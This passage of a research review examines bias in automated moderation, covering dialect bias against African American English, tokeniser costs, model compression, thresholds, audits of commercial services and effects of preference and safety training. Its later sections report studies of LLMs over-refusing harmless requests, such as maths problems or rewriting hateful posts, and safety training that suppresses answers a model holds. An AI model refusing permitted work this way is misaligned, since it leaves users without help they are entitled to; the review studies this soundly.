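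Other swear words and topic could each explain some of the remainder. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) identified two topics that were especially common among abusive tweets in the Founta dataset, one of them strongly associated with AAE. A classifier could learn to penalise that topic and so penalise AAE too. But *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) found that Perspective and an open-source alternative gave heavy users of AAE substantially higher toxicity scores even when the subject was nearly the same.

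Kim and colleagues' harmless prompts described everyday photographs. An older open-source filter flagged 15.6% of them in Standard English and 32.4% in AAE. Random typos barely changed the false positive rate, even though they altered the prompts about as much as AAE did by a standard measure of similarity in meaning. This means the filter was reacting to something about the dialect and not just to unfamiliar spelling. But it flagged Indian English about as often as Standard English, and Jamaican English less often.

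### Trying to make a classifier ignore dialect

Xia and colleagues tried to correct the classifier without changing its data. They trained a second model, called an adversary, to guess from the classifier's internal representation of a tweet whether the tweet was in AAE. They then trained the classifier to predict toxicity while keeping the adversary's guesses close to chance:

loss = α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5)

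On the Founta dataset, Xia and colleagues' method of training a classifier to ignore dialect reduced the false positive rate for the "abusive" label on AAE tweets from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell by about one point. On the Davidson dataset, the false positive rate for the "offensive" label rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the Davidson test set had too few harmless AAE tweets to show an improvement. But the method also failed to help on a separate sample of 20,000 AAE tweets, so the training data were probably part of the problem. When 97% of AAE examples are labeled toxic, a classifier can hardly learn to ignore the dialect without also losing much of its ability to detect toxicity.

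Zhou and colleagues tried two other methods, but models trained with either one still disproportionately flagged AAE. The first method discouraged the model from relying on known warning signs, such as swear words or dialect, and the second removed training examples that seemed too easy. One version of the first method, which discouraged reliance on swear words, also reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%.

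### Has the gap narrowed?

Older classifiers still score AAE as more toxic than Standard American English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in each dialect through toxic-bert, a widely used open model. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for Standard American English. Ghimire treated all the tweets as harmless and did not control for swearing, so the difference does not measure error alone. Toxic-bert was trained on Jigsaw's comment data, not the Twitter datasets, which suggests that Twitter keyword searches are not the only source of the problem.

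Kim and colleagues found more encouraging results for OpenAI's moderation system, which flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts in Standard English and 0.1% in AAE. It caught slightly fewer toxic prompts in AAE (26.9%) than in Standard English (30.0%), and typos alone could explain about a third of that difference. But the system missed 70% of toxic prompts even in Standard English, so it may avoid false positives simply by flagging very little. The AAE prompts were also machine-translated, and no native speakers checked them.

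Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small LLMs rate the toxicity of statements that software had converted into ten English dialects. On average, the models' accuracy differed by only 2 to 4 percentage points from their accuracy on standard English. But false positive rates can differ greatly even when accuracy is similar, as Sap and colleagues' results showed. The models also agreed with human ratings only about half the time across all the languages tested.

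Research on related tasks suggests caution. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini missed joy in AAE tweets at least 3.5 times as often as in other tweets. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often score AAE lower. The systems in Chance and Chang's audit did worst on the n-word. By contrast, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open chatbots refused more requests when users said they were Black, but hardly any when the instructions were in AAE. If moderation models behave similarly, telling them a writer's race could have the opposite effect to the one it had on Sap and colleagues' annotators.

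The false positive gap may therefore have nearly closed in at least one commercial system, but none of these researchers tested a current LLM or guard model on real AAE posts that AAE speakers had labelled for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that automated moderation still judges posts by their surface wording, but it cites the 2019 studies for its point about AAE.

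### What can be concluded about the cause

The training data seem to matter more than the type of classifier. Dialect gaps appeared both in classifiers that counted words and in neural networks that processed words in context, and Kim and colleagues could create or remove a gap in the same model by changing only its training examples. Model design affects how strongly a classifier reacts to a swear word, but it probably isn't the main cause of the gaps.

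The evidence does not show how much sampling and labelling each contribute to the errors. Either can produce a dataset in which most AAE examples are labelled toxic, and a classifier would learn much the same association from it in both cases. Sampling can create a gap without any mistaken labels. Mistaken labels probably widen it, but the experiment in which annotators were told about dialect and race cannot show by how much.

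The Davidson dataset's "offensive" category covers language containing offensive terms, even when their use is not necessarily inappropriate. An annotator could correctly label "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive without thinking that a platform should remove it. If a platform then treated "offensive" as a violation, part of the bias would come from that decision, and more accurate annotators would not remove that part.

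## Bias from classifier design and thresholds

Even if most of the bias against AAE came from training data, "architectural bias" can still usefully mean bias that would change if developers kept the same posts and labels but changed the design. The design includes how the model splits text, what information it receives, how large it is, whether a prompt can change its rules and where the platform sets the threshold.

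A classifier can inherit bias from its training data, magnify that bias or add new bias through its design. It inherits bias if it learns that "gay" predicts abuse because a keyword search collected mostly abusive posts containing the word. It magnifies bias if only 60% of the training comments with an identity term are toxic but it flags every comment with the term. It adds bias if its design would make it treat groups differently even with equally good data for each.

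### Word order and missing context

The simplest classifiers count words. "Muslims hate extremists" and "extremists hate Muslims" contain the same three words, so a classifier that counts single words gives them the same score, whatever data it learned from. Counting pairs of words would distinguish these two sentences, but it wouldn't connect a long quotation of abuse to a sentence condemning it three lines later. These classifiers are therefore more likely to wrongly flag people who quote abuse to answer it than people who never mention it.

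Harris and colleagues' results with swear words in African American English tweets suggest that models that read context, such as BERT, don't always use it well. If a slur almost always appears in abuse in the training data, learning the exceptions does little to reduce a model's training error.

Many classifiers receive only the text of a single post, without its author, photo or thread, so they often lack the context needed to judge it. Suppose the Pride caption appears in 100 posts, 70 of them affectionate and 30 abusive. A classifier that receives only the words must give all 100 the same score, so any threshold either removes them all, including the 70 affectionate ones, or leaves them all up, including the 30 abusive ones. Even with more data or a larger model, it would make at least 30 errors.

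Adding information about the author has risks too. Garg, Masud and colleagues point out that telling annotators about a speaker's background can help them recognise harmless language but also trigger their prejudices. A model could also learn to treat some authors as suspect, and the platform would have to collect or guess its users' sexual orientation or race. The photo and the rest of the thread are less sensitive and would often provide enough context.

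### Languages that take more tokens

Before a language model processes a post, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word usually takes one token, while a word in another language may take several. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared 17 tokenisers on the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. They divided the number of tokens in each language by the number in English:

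premium = tokens in the translation / tokens in English

GPT-4's tokeniser used 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for the same text in English, 3.0 times as many for Arabic, 11.7 times for Burmese and 15 times for Shan, a language of Myanmar. It split one Shan word for "you" into nine tokens.

Many services charge by the token and take longer to process text with more tokens, so a platform with a fixed budget could check fewer posts in Burmese than in English. Length limits can also cause mistakes. If a classifier reads at most 512 tokens, a 400-token English comment fits, but its Arabic translation would take about 1,200 tokens, and the classifier would miss more than half of it. Length limits matter less for short posts and for newer models that accept long inputs.

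The small share of Burmese or Shan in the tokenisers' training text probably explains only part of these gaps. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on one of 97 languages. Even among tokenisers with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, the number of tokens needed for the same content varied widely.

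Training a tokenizer on translations of the same material didn't meaningfully help the seven languages tested, which were among the worst affected. Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language did help, and so did allowing tokens to span the spaces between words. The usual ban on such tokens affects languages differently because some use more spaces than others to say the same thing. This is probably the clearest example of bias introduced by a design choice. Processing raw bytes instead of tokens doesn't remove the disparity between languages, since Petrov and colleagues found that the same text takes over four times as many bytes in Burmese as in Chinese.

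It is less clear that extra tokens cause moderation mistakes. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) found that speakers of many languages paid more for OpenAI's language models and got poorer results, but a shortage of training data could explain the poorer results. Arnett and colleagues cite experiments in English that found no relationship between token count and model performance. *TokEval* (2026), which presents tools for comparing tokenisers, still links tokenisation to higher costs and worse performance for underserved languages, but its fairness measures cover only the costs. None of these studies measured errors on hate speech.

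### Stereotypes from pretraining

Developers often build a classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on labelled posts. The pretrained model may already associate "Muslim" with "dangerous". According to the bias transfer hypothesis, such stereotypes carry over into the classifier's mistakes. If so, removing them from one pretrained model could improve every classifier built on it.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this on RoBERTa, an older language model, using the same Wikipedia comments as Dixon and colleagues. To measure stereotypes, they had the model complete phrases about people from different groups and scored how negative the completions were. They then altered the model before fine-tuning, for example by applying a debiasing algorithm, adding random noise or skipping pretraining.

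These changes made little difference to the bias after fine-tuning. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias in false positives, but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The model without pretraining was also much less accurate (67.4% compared with 94.3%), so its mistakes may have had different causes.

A statistical analysis suggested that the fine-tuning data mattered more than pretraining. A one-standard-deviation increase in negative associations went with a 3.7% rise in the false positive rate, while a 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data went with a 6.3% rise. But removing comments mentioning identity terms from the fine-tuning data was ineffective when the model had been pretrained. Pretraining may therefore make bias harder to remove even when it isn't the main source.

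In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) argue that Steed and colleagues measured stereotypes unreliably and that earlier studies used unbalanced test sets. They fine-tuned three models on Jigsaw's comments and built a balanced test set by swapping identity terms. As unfairness rose, one of their three measures of stereotypes consistently rose, another consistently fell, and the third showed no clear pattern. Results from only three models are weak evidence that stereotypes transfer. Like Steed and colleagues, they found that the debiasing algorithm used in both studies mostly failed to improve fairness.

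Elsafoury and colleagues made classifiers fairer by balancing how often the fine-tuning data mentioned each group. This is better evidence that classifiers inherit bias from fine-tuning data than that they magnify it. Although the researchers call the problem "overamplification", they measured it by counting training comments about each group.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* reports more success with reducing bias before the final training. An initial round of fine-tuning reduced the model's bias, and the benefit carried over to new hate speech and toxicity classifiers. This may work better than the debiasing algorithm because it changes how the model performs a task, not just how it represents certain words.

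All this evidence comes from older models that researchers fine-tuned for a task. Stereotypes from pretraining could matter more when a platform prompts a general LLM without fine-tuning it.

### What compression does to small groups

Checking every post with a large model is expensive, so companies often compress models. Pruning removes some of a model's parameters, quantisation stores parameters less precisely, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Average accuracy may barely change, which can hide a larger drop in accuracy for a small group.

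In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Blond men appeared in 0.85% of the training photos and blond women in 14%. Pruning 95% of the network lowered its overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but raised the false positive rate by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the men's rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4% and the women's from 4.1% to 4.4%. The share of blond people the network missed rose by about 8 percentage points for women and 5 for men, although it already missed 63% of blond men before compression. Whether compression hurts the rarer group most therefore depends on which errors one counts and whether one measures the relative or absolute increase.

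Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of compression on toxicity classifiers in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness*. On comments that mentioned an identity group, BERT had an AUC of 0.918. Pruning 90% of the model lowered the AUC to 0.915, and quantisation lowered it to 0.917. DistilBERT, a distilled version, scored 0.878, but another distilled model scored 0.917, so the method of distillation affects how much performance is lost.

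DistilBERT differed from BERT mainly in being more likely to over-moderate harmless comments that mentioned a group. Its AUC for telling these comments from toxic ones that didn't mention a group was 0.892, compared with 0.934 for BERT. For telling toxic comments that mentioned a group from harmless ones that didn't, the two models were almost equal (0.972 and 0.975).

Research on newer language models also suggests that averages can mislead. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes tests of 50 quantised models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, while average bias scores moved by less than 2%. The effects on different demographic groups differed by up to 18.6%. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) calls the effect of compression on bias an open question, but cites two comparisons in which pruning was riskier than quantisation. These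 results are a good reason to compare a moderation model's verdicts on each group before and after compression, although they aren't about moderation.

### How one threshold produces unequal errors

Using the same threshold for every post can produce very unequal errors if the classifier scores posts about one group higher. Suppose the scores for harmless posts about group A form a bell curve centred on 0.3, and those for violations form a curve centred on 0.6. For group B, the centres are 0.4 and 0.7. All four curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier separates violations from harmless posts equally well for both groups (an AUC of 0.98), but it scores posts about B 0.1 higher on average.

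| Threshold | Harmless posts flagged, A | Harmless posts flagged, B | Violations missed, A | Violations missed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.6 for both | 0.1% | 2.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

With a threshold of 0.5, harmless posts about B are seven times as likely to be flagged as harmless posts about A. Raising the threshold to 0.6 shrinks the gap in wrongly flagged posts from 13.6 percentage points to about 2, but widens the gap in missed violations from 13.6 points to 34. A platform that requires more confidence before removing posts, as Meta said in 2025 that it would, could therefore reduce over-moderation of one community while leaving another less protected.

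Separate thresholds solve the problem here because the two groups' scores differ only by a constant amount. Real scores may differ in more complicated ways, and then separate thresholds might equalise one kind of error but not the other. The platform would also have to decide which group each post is about, and explain why it removed one post but not another with the same score. Correcting the scores seems better where possible.

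### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited Perspective and moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, so the results apply to the versions available then.

The study used four datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful or toxic texts and harmless ones. Civil Comments contains fairly long news comments, and HateXplain contains short, often explicit posts. SBIC and the partly machine-generated ToxiGen have more implicit hate, which conveys hostility without slurs or open threats. For example, one ToxiGen sentence claims that the amount of melanin in people's skin determines their worth.

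Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
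| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

OpenAI's last figure, 33.2%, is probably a misprint. The paper gives OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%, which would imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful sentences.

Perspective missed three-quarters of ToxiGen's hateful sentences, although its AUC of 82.9% means it usually scored hateful sentences above harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful sentences, but it would also have increased over-moderation on HateXplain, where Perspective already flagged 42.3% of harmless posts.

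Perspective offered customers some help choosing a threshold, explaining for instance that a comment scored 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one scored 0.7. The score expresses how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Google left testing to the customer and warned, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

Hartmann and colleagues measured the services' reliance on identity terms by swapping 34 terms for counterparts, such as "Muslim" for "Christian", in about 35,000 pairs of sentences. "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores the most consistently, across all services and both sets of sentences. The average gap for "gay" was 0.24. Amazon's service had the largest gaps overall, for Muslim and Jewish terms, and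 OpenAI's seemed the least biased.

The researchers also used SHAP, a method that masks different words to estimate how much each one raised or lowered the score. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" contributed to false positives, while "lucky", "brave" and "health" contributed to false negatives. A hateful sentence could apparently escape detection because it contained pleasant words.

Two researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% of the false positives were neutral mentions of a group, and 6% to 9% were counter-speech, which challenges or condemns hate. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of the false positives sampled from OpenAI and 6% of those from Amazon, but none of those from Google or Perspective. Among the false negatives, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target by an unusual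 name that the service seemed not to recognise.

These figures are shares of the errors, not error rates. The datasets don't record how many harmless posts were counter-speech or contained reclaimed slurs, so the audit shows that the services wrongly flag such posts but can't show how often. The readers also judged that 7% to 12% of the supposed false negatives were not hateful, contrary to their original labels.

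The services tended to over-moderate posts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's service was especially poor at detecting hate against Asian and Latino people. The services also had trouble detecting implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people. In a ToxiGen test where half the sentences were about this group, Microsoft's AUC was 49%, no better than guessing.

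In ToxiGen, Google's false positive rate reached 99% for some groups and was worst for Jewish and disabled people. The way the researchers combined scores may explain part of this. For each service, they took the highest score among the categories they judged relevant, and the paper's list for Google includes "Religion & belief" and "Health". If they counted those categories, a harmless sentence about Judaism or disability could be marked as hate merely because of its subject. Both "Muslim" and "Christian" may also have triggered the religion category, which could explain why swapping one for the other barely changed Google's scores, a result that puzzled the researchers.

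Newer systems may have fewer of these problems, but those that Machlovi and colleagues tested later still struggled with slurs and implied hate.

### Why an outside audit can't identify the cause

The services return scores, but outsiders can't inspect the training posts, the labels or the model's internal numbers. An auditor can show that "gay" raises a score, but keyword searches, annotators' prejudices, pretraining or poor compression could each be the cause. SHAP identifies the words that influenced a verdict but doesn't show why the model learned to react to them.

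Hartmann and colleagues suggest that most training sentences containing "gay" were labelled hateful, and that the data contained too few attacks on Asian and Latino people. Both explanations are plausible, but the audit couldn't test them. Someone with access to the system could retrain it on relabelled posts, add harmless examples or compare its outputs before and after compression. The threshold is easier to study from outside, because an auditor with the scores can recalculate the errors for any threshold. But on a social media platform, outsiders usually see only whether a post stayed up.

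Perspective was the only one of the five services that discussed where its training data came from. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues note that this access doesn't cover separate moderation services such as Perspective. A forum that buys such a service may be able to measure the service's mistakes without learning what caused them.

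## Bias from preference data and safety training in language models

When a platform prompts an LLM with its moderation policy, the model's decisions also depend on how its developer trained it after pretraining. Through that training, the model can pick up annotators' preferences and the developer's view of what it should refuse.

### From example answers to a reward model

After pretraining, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. For safety, they include harmful requests paired with refusals.

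Next, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Suppose the prompt asks whether the Pride caption breaks a rule against hate speech. Answer A says it does because it contains a slur, and answer B says the writer is using the slur affectionately. The annotators only have to pick one, so the data may not record why they preferred it.

Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score *r*, such that the gap between two scores predicts which answer annotators will choose:

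P(A over B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%.

In the last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the LLM writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the LLM on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes DPO as simpler and cheaper, but it still depends on the same annotators' choices.

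### How averaging hides a minority's preference

Suppose one group makes up 80% of the annotators and prefers A with probability 0.7. The other 20% prefer A with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

The reward gap that predicts this rate is ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. The reward model therefore scores A above B for everyone, even though the smaller group chose B nine times out of ten. Separate reward models would have gaps of 0.85 for the larger group and −2.20 for the smaller one, so the smaller group had a much stronger preference. As with majority votes, hiring more annotators from the same pool would not help the smaller group. B would score higher only if the smaller group made up more than a third of the pool.

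Further training can turn this slight lead into near-uniform behaviour. Developers usually penalise the LLM for drifting from its earlier version, with a strength β. If training fully succeeds, it changes the odds of A over B like this:

new odds = old odds × *e*^(0.32 / β)

If the LLM was equally likely to give either answer before training and β is 0.1, it will give A about 96% of the time at the optimum. Real training rarely gets that far, but it pushes the LLM in that direction.

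The arithmetic doesn't show which group is right. If the smaller group wanted anti-gay abuse to stay up, most platforms would be glad that group was outvoted.

### What annotators consider fair moderation

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 online workers to compare pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that were similar except for the group they mentioned. The workers said whether it would be unfair to delete only one comment in a pair, and guessed how the "average American" would answer. Earlier annotators had disagreed especially often about the 1,500 pairs used.

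The table gives each group's odds of accepting different treatment for the two comments, relative to a comparison group. A figure below 1 means the group was more likely to insist on equal treatment.

| Annotators | Compared with | Own view | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Non-white | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |
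| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school education | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Race and LGBTQ+ identity made no significant difference to people's own views. But LGBTQ+ annotators were more likely to think that the average American would accept unequal treatment. Developers could therefore get different data by asking "What is fair?" and "What would most people think is fair?", even from the same annotators. (The paper's discussion of age reverses the direction in its own results table, which the figures here follow.)

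Lerner and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on labels from different gender, race, age and political groups. They had too few labels recording annotators' own opinions, so the classifiers learned to predict annotators' guesses about the average American's opinion. The older data they added did not record LGBTQ+ identity, so they could not train a classifier on LGBTQ+ annotators' labels.

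Training on a group's labels did not reliably make a classifier better at predicting that group's judgements. The classifier trained on non-white annotators' labels predicted non-white annotators' judgements with a balanced accuracy of 55.6%, where 50% is chance, while the one trained on white annotators' labels scored 58.4% on the same task. Differences in the amount of data or disagreement within each group might explain this. So a developer can't assume that a reward model trained on gay annotators' choices will represent gay users well.

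A majority vote among the group classifiers worked better than a single classifier trained on everyone's labels. It significantly improved accuracy for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly reduced it for none. Lerner and colleagues attribute the gain to giving each group equal weight. However, combining several models often improves accuracy regardless of who labelled the data, so a vote among classifiers trained on labels from randomly chosen annotators would have been a fairer comparison.

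### Reward models and African American English

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They used software to convert the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE), applying ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

All 17 models were less accurate at picking the preferred answer in African American English (AAE) than in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model picked a refusal when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, but picked an answer that gave a PIN when the request was in AAE. Another model made the opposite mistake on a question about having a sick dog put down. It picked a sympathetic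 reply when the answers were in mainstream English, but a refusal when they were in AAE.

The second test compared scores for the same text in each dialect. On the converted texts, every model scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference.

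This weakens the claim that reward models generally score AAE lower. AAE speakers had rated the spelling conversions only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have scored them lower because the text was odd. The human-written pairs have a different weakness, because most were tweets with no prompt, and reward models normally score answers to prompts. Testing random misspellings, as Kim and colleagues did with an image generator's filter, would help show whether dialect or unusual text lowers the scores.

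In the third test, all the models gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in AAE. Training a chatbot to maximize these scores would therefore discourage it from replying in the user's dialect. AAE speakers would not necessarily object to this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

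The drop in accuracy matters more for moderation because it suggests that reward models have more trouble telling good answers from bad ones when the text is in AAE. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the datasets used to train reward models, which could partly explain the drop. But they tested only the reward models, not the moderation decisions of LLMs trained with them.

### When harmless wording triggers a refusal

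Refusal training teaches a model to link harmful requests with refusals, but every harmful request also contains harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) isolated the harmless words by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of requests from a safety training set. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally.

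They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had almost no tendency to refuse. Its training objective combined two errors:

loss = α × (error on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests with helpful answers)

| Harmless request | Refused before training | After refusals only (α = 1) | After a mixture (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful original | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
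| Loosely reworded | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model refused less often as the wording moved away from that of the training requests, as one would expect if it had learned to react to the wording. Training on ordinary instructions did not correct this well. In one comparison, a model trained with about 22,000 of them still refused 95.8% of a set of maths problems. Replacing them with 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones reduced that to 1.0%, though on one safety benchmark the share of harmful requests that got past the model's refusals rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. These rates show how strongly refusals can attach to harmless wording, but they are a poor guide to commercial models, because no company would release a chatbot that refused most maths problems.

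Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained models on a milder mixture of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic requests with refusals. Their two larger models learned to refuse over 90% of toxic requests, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless requests that resemble toxic ones, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Both refusal rates rose together throughout training.

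Lu and colleagues explain this by how similarly two requests affect the model's parameters during training. If the model learns to refuse a toxic request *x*, the change in its probability of refusing another request *x′* is roughly proportional to their similarity *K*:

ΔP(refusal of *x′*) ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*)

The model's representations of toxic requests and harmless requests that resemble them remained highly similar during ordinary refusal training. Lu and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage that trains the model to represent the two kinds differently, which reduced unnecessary refusals.

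Neither paper tested whether identity terms trigger refusals, but the mechanism could plausibly affect a community just as a shortage of harmless examples does in classifier training. If the training data include many refused requests for anti-gay jokes but few ordinary questions that mention gay people, the word "gay" may itself make a refusal more likely.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, come closer to moderation. They asked nine LLMs to rewrite hateful posts without the toxicity, which is a harmless task with hateful content. Depending on the model and dataset, 3% to 32% of the responses were refusals or added unwanted moral advice. To compare targets, they calculated:

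bias ratio = category's share of refusals / category's share of all posts

A ratio above 1 means the category made up a larger share of the refusals than of the posts. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality and 1.49 for religion, and it was also above 1 for political ideologies, race and sexual orientation. For gender and sex it was 0.81.

The models also tended to refuse the more toxic posts, and the ratio doesn't adjust for toxicity. If the posts about religion were more toxic, that alone could raise their ratio. Swear words explain fewer of the refusals, since only about 20% of the refused posts from one dataset, HateXplain, contained any.

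Translating English posts into Chinese for the task and translating the results back reduced refusals from 11.8% to 1.1%. The meaning was roughly the same, so the models seem to have been reacting to something about the English wording, or their safety training may have been weaker in Chinese. But refusing to rewrite a post is different from judging that it breaks a rule, so the same model might refuse to rewrite the Pride caption and still classify it correctly.

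### Over-sensitivity without offensive words

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's toxicity verdicts on comments that human annotators had judged harmless. The model was more likely to flag comments containing offensive terms, but roughly half of its false positives contained none, because harmless comments without such terms were far more numerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are."

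To look for other causes, the researchers collected short comments that three models had wrongly flagged and asked each model to imagine who had written them and in what situation. Software then measured whether the imagined scenario was closer than the original comment to a topic such as healthcare or politics:

gap = similarity(topic, scenario) − similarity(topic, comment)

For each topic, the researchers subtracted the share of negative gaps from the share of positive ones. They then compared the result for wrongly flagged comments with the result for comments the model had correctly passed. Debate, conspiracy and politics were among the topics most strongly associated with false positives. Associations with racial and gender groups were weaker, and those for Black people were close to zero in all three models.

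Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the imagined scenarios don't show why a model flagged a comment, so they tested the topics more directly by adding a short introduction to each of 5,000 harmless comments. Compared with a neutral introduction, one saying that the comment came from a discussion about politics raised the false positive rate by 0.26 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.60 for Llama 3.1.

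The introduction caused at most about nine extra mistakes per thousand comments, so a model's associations with politics can't account for much of its over-sensitivity, at least when a single phrase supplies the topic. The experiment didn't test introductions that mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. Wang and colleagues suggest the associations could come from pretraining data or from safety training that penalises certain themes too heavily, but they tested neither explanation.

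### Does safety training add bias or reveal it?

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text and may not follow an instruction to judge a post. It may already associate gay people with abuse, but this bias might not show until later training teaches the model to give verdicts. Safety training could also add a bias that the base model didn't have.

The best way to tell these apart is to test the same model after each stage of training. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the models' answers with surveys of people there. They focused on 29 questions that safety training was likely to affect, on subjects such as domestic violence and acceptance of LGBTQ+ people.

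| Stage of OLMo-32B | Refused sensitive questions | Accuracy of the answers it gave (1 = matches the survey average) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled, but the answers that remained did not get worse. When models refused, Zahraei and colleagues also examined the probabilities the models had assigned to the possible answers. Across the models, the answers these probabilities implied were slightly closer to the surveys than the answers the models gave openly (0.718 compared with 0.690). The researchers call this the "alignment veto", meaning that safety training blocks a reasonable answer the model already has.

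The rise in refusals is good evidence that the later stages added something. The evidence about hidden answers is weaker, because the questions the models refused may differ in difficulty from those they answered. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the average advantage for hidden answers disappeared. Refusals also did not explain every failure. On nine of the 29 questions, most of them about gender equality, the models answered readily but their answers were far from the survey results.

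Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, found more evidence of bias left over from pretraining. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B with three preference-based methods and measured its attitudes to AAE speakers before and after. They gave the model a tweet in AAE or standard English, followed by "He is", and recorded the probability of various adjectives. For each adjective *t* and each of *n* pairs of tweets with the same meaning, the score was:

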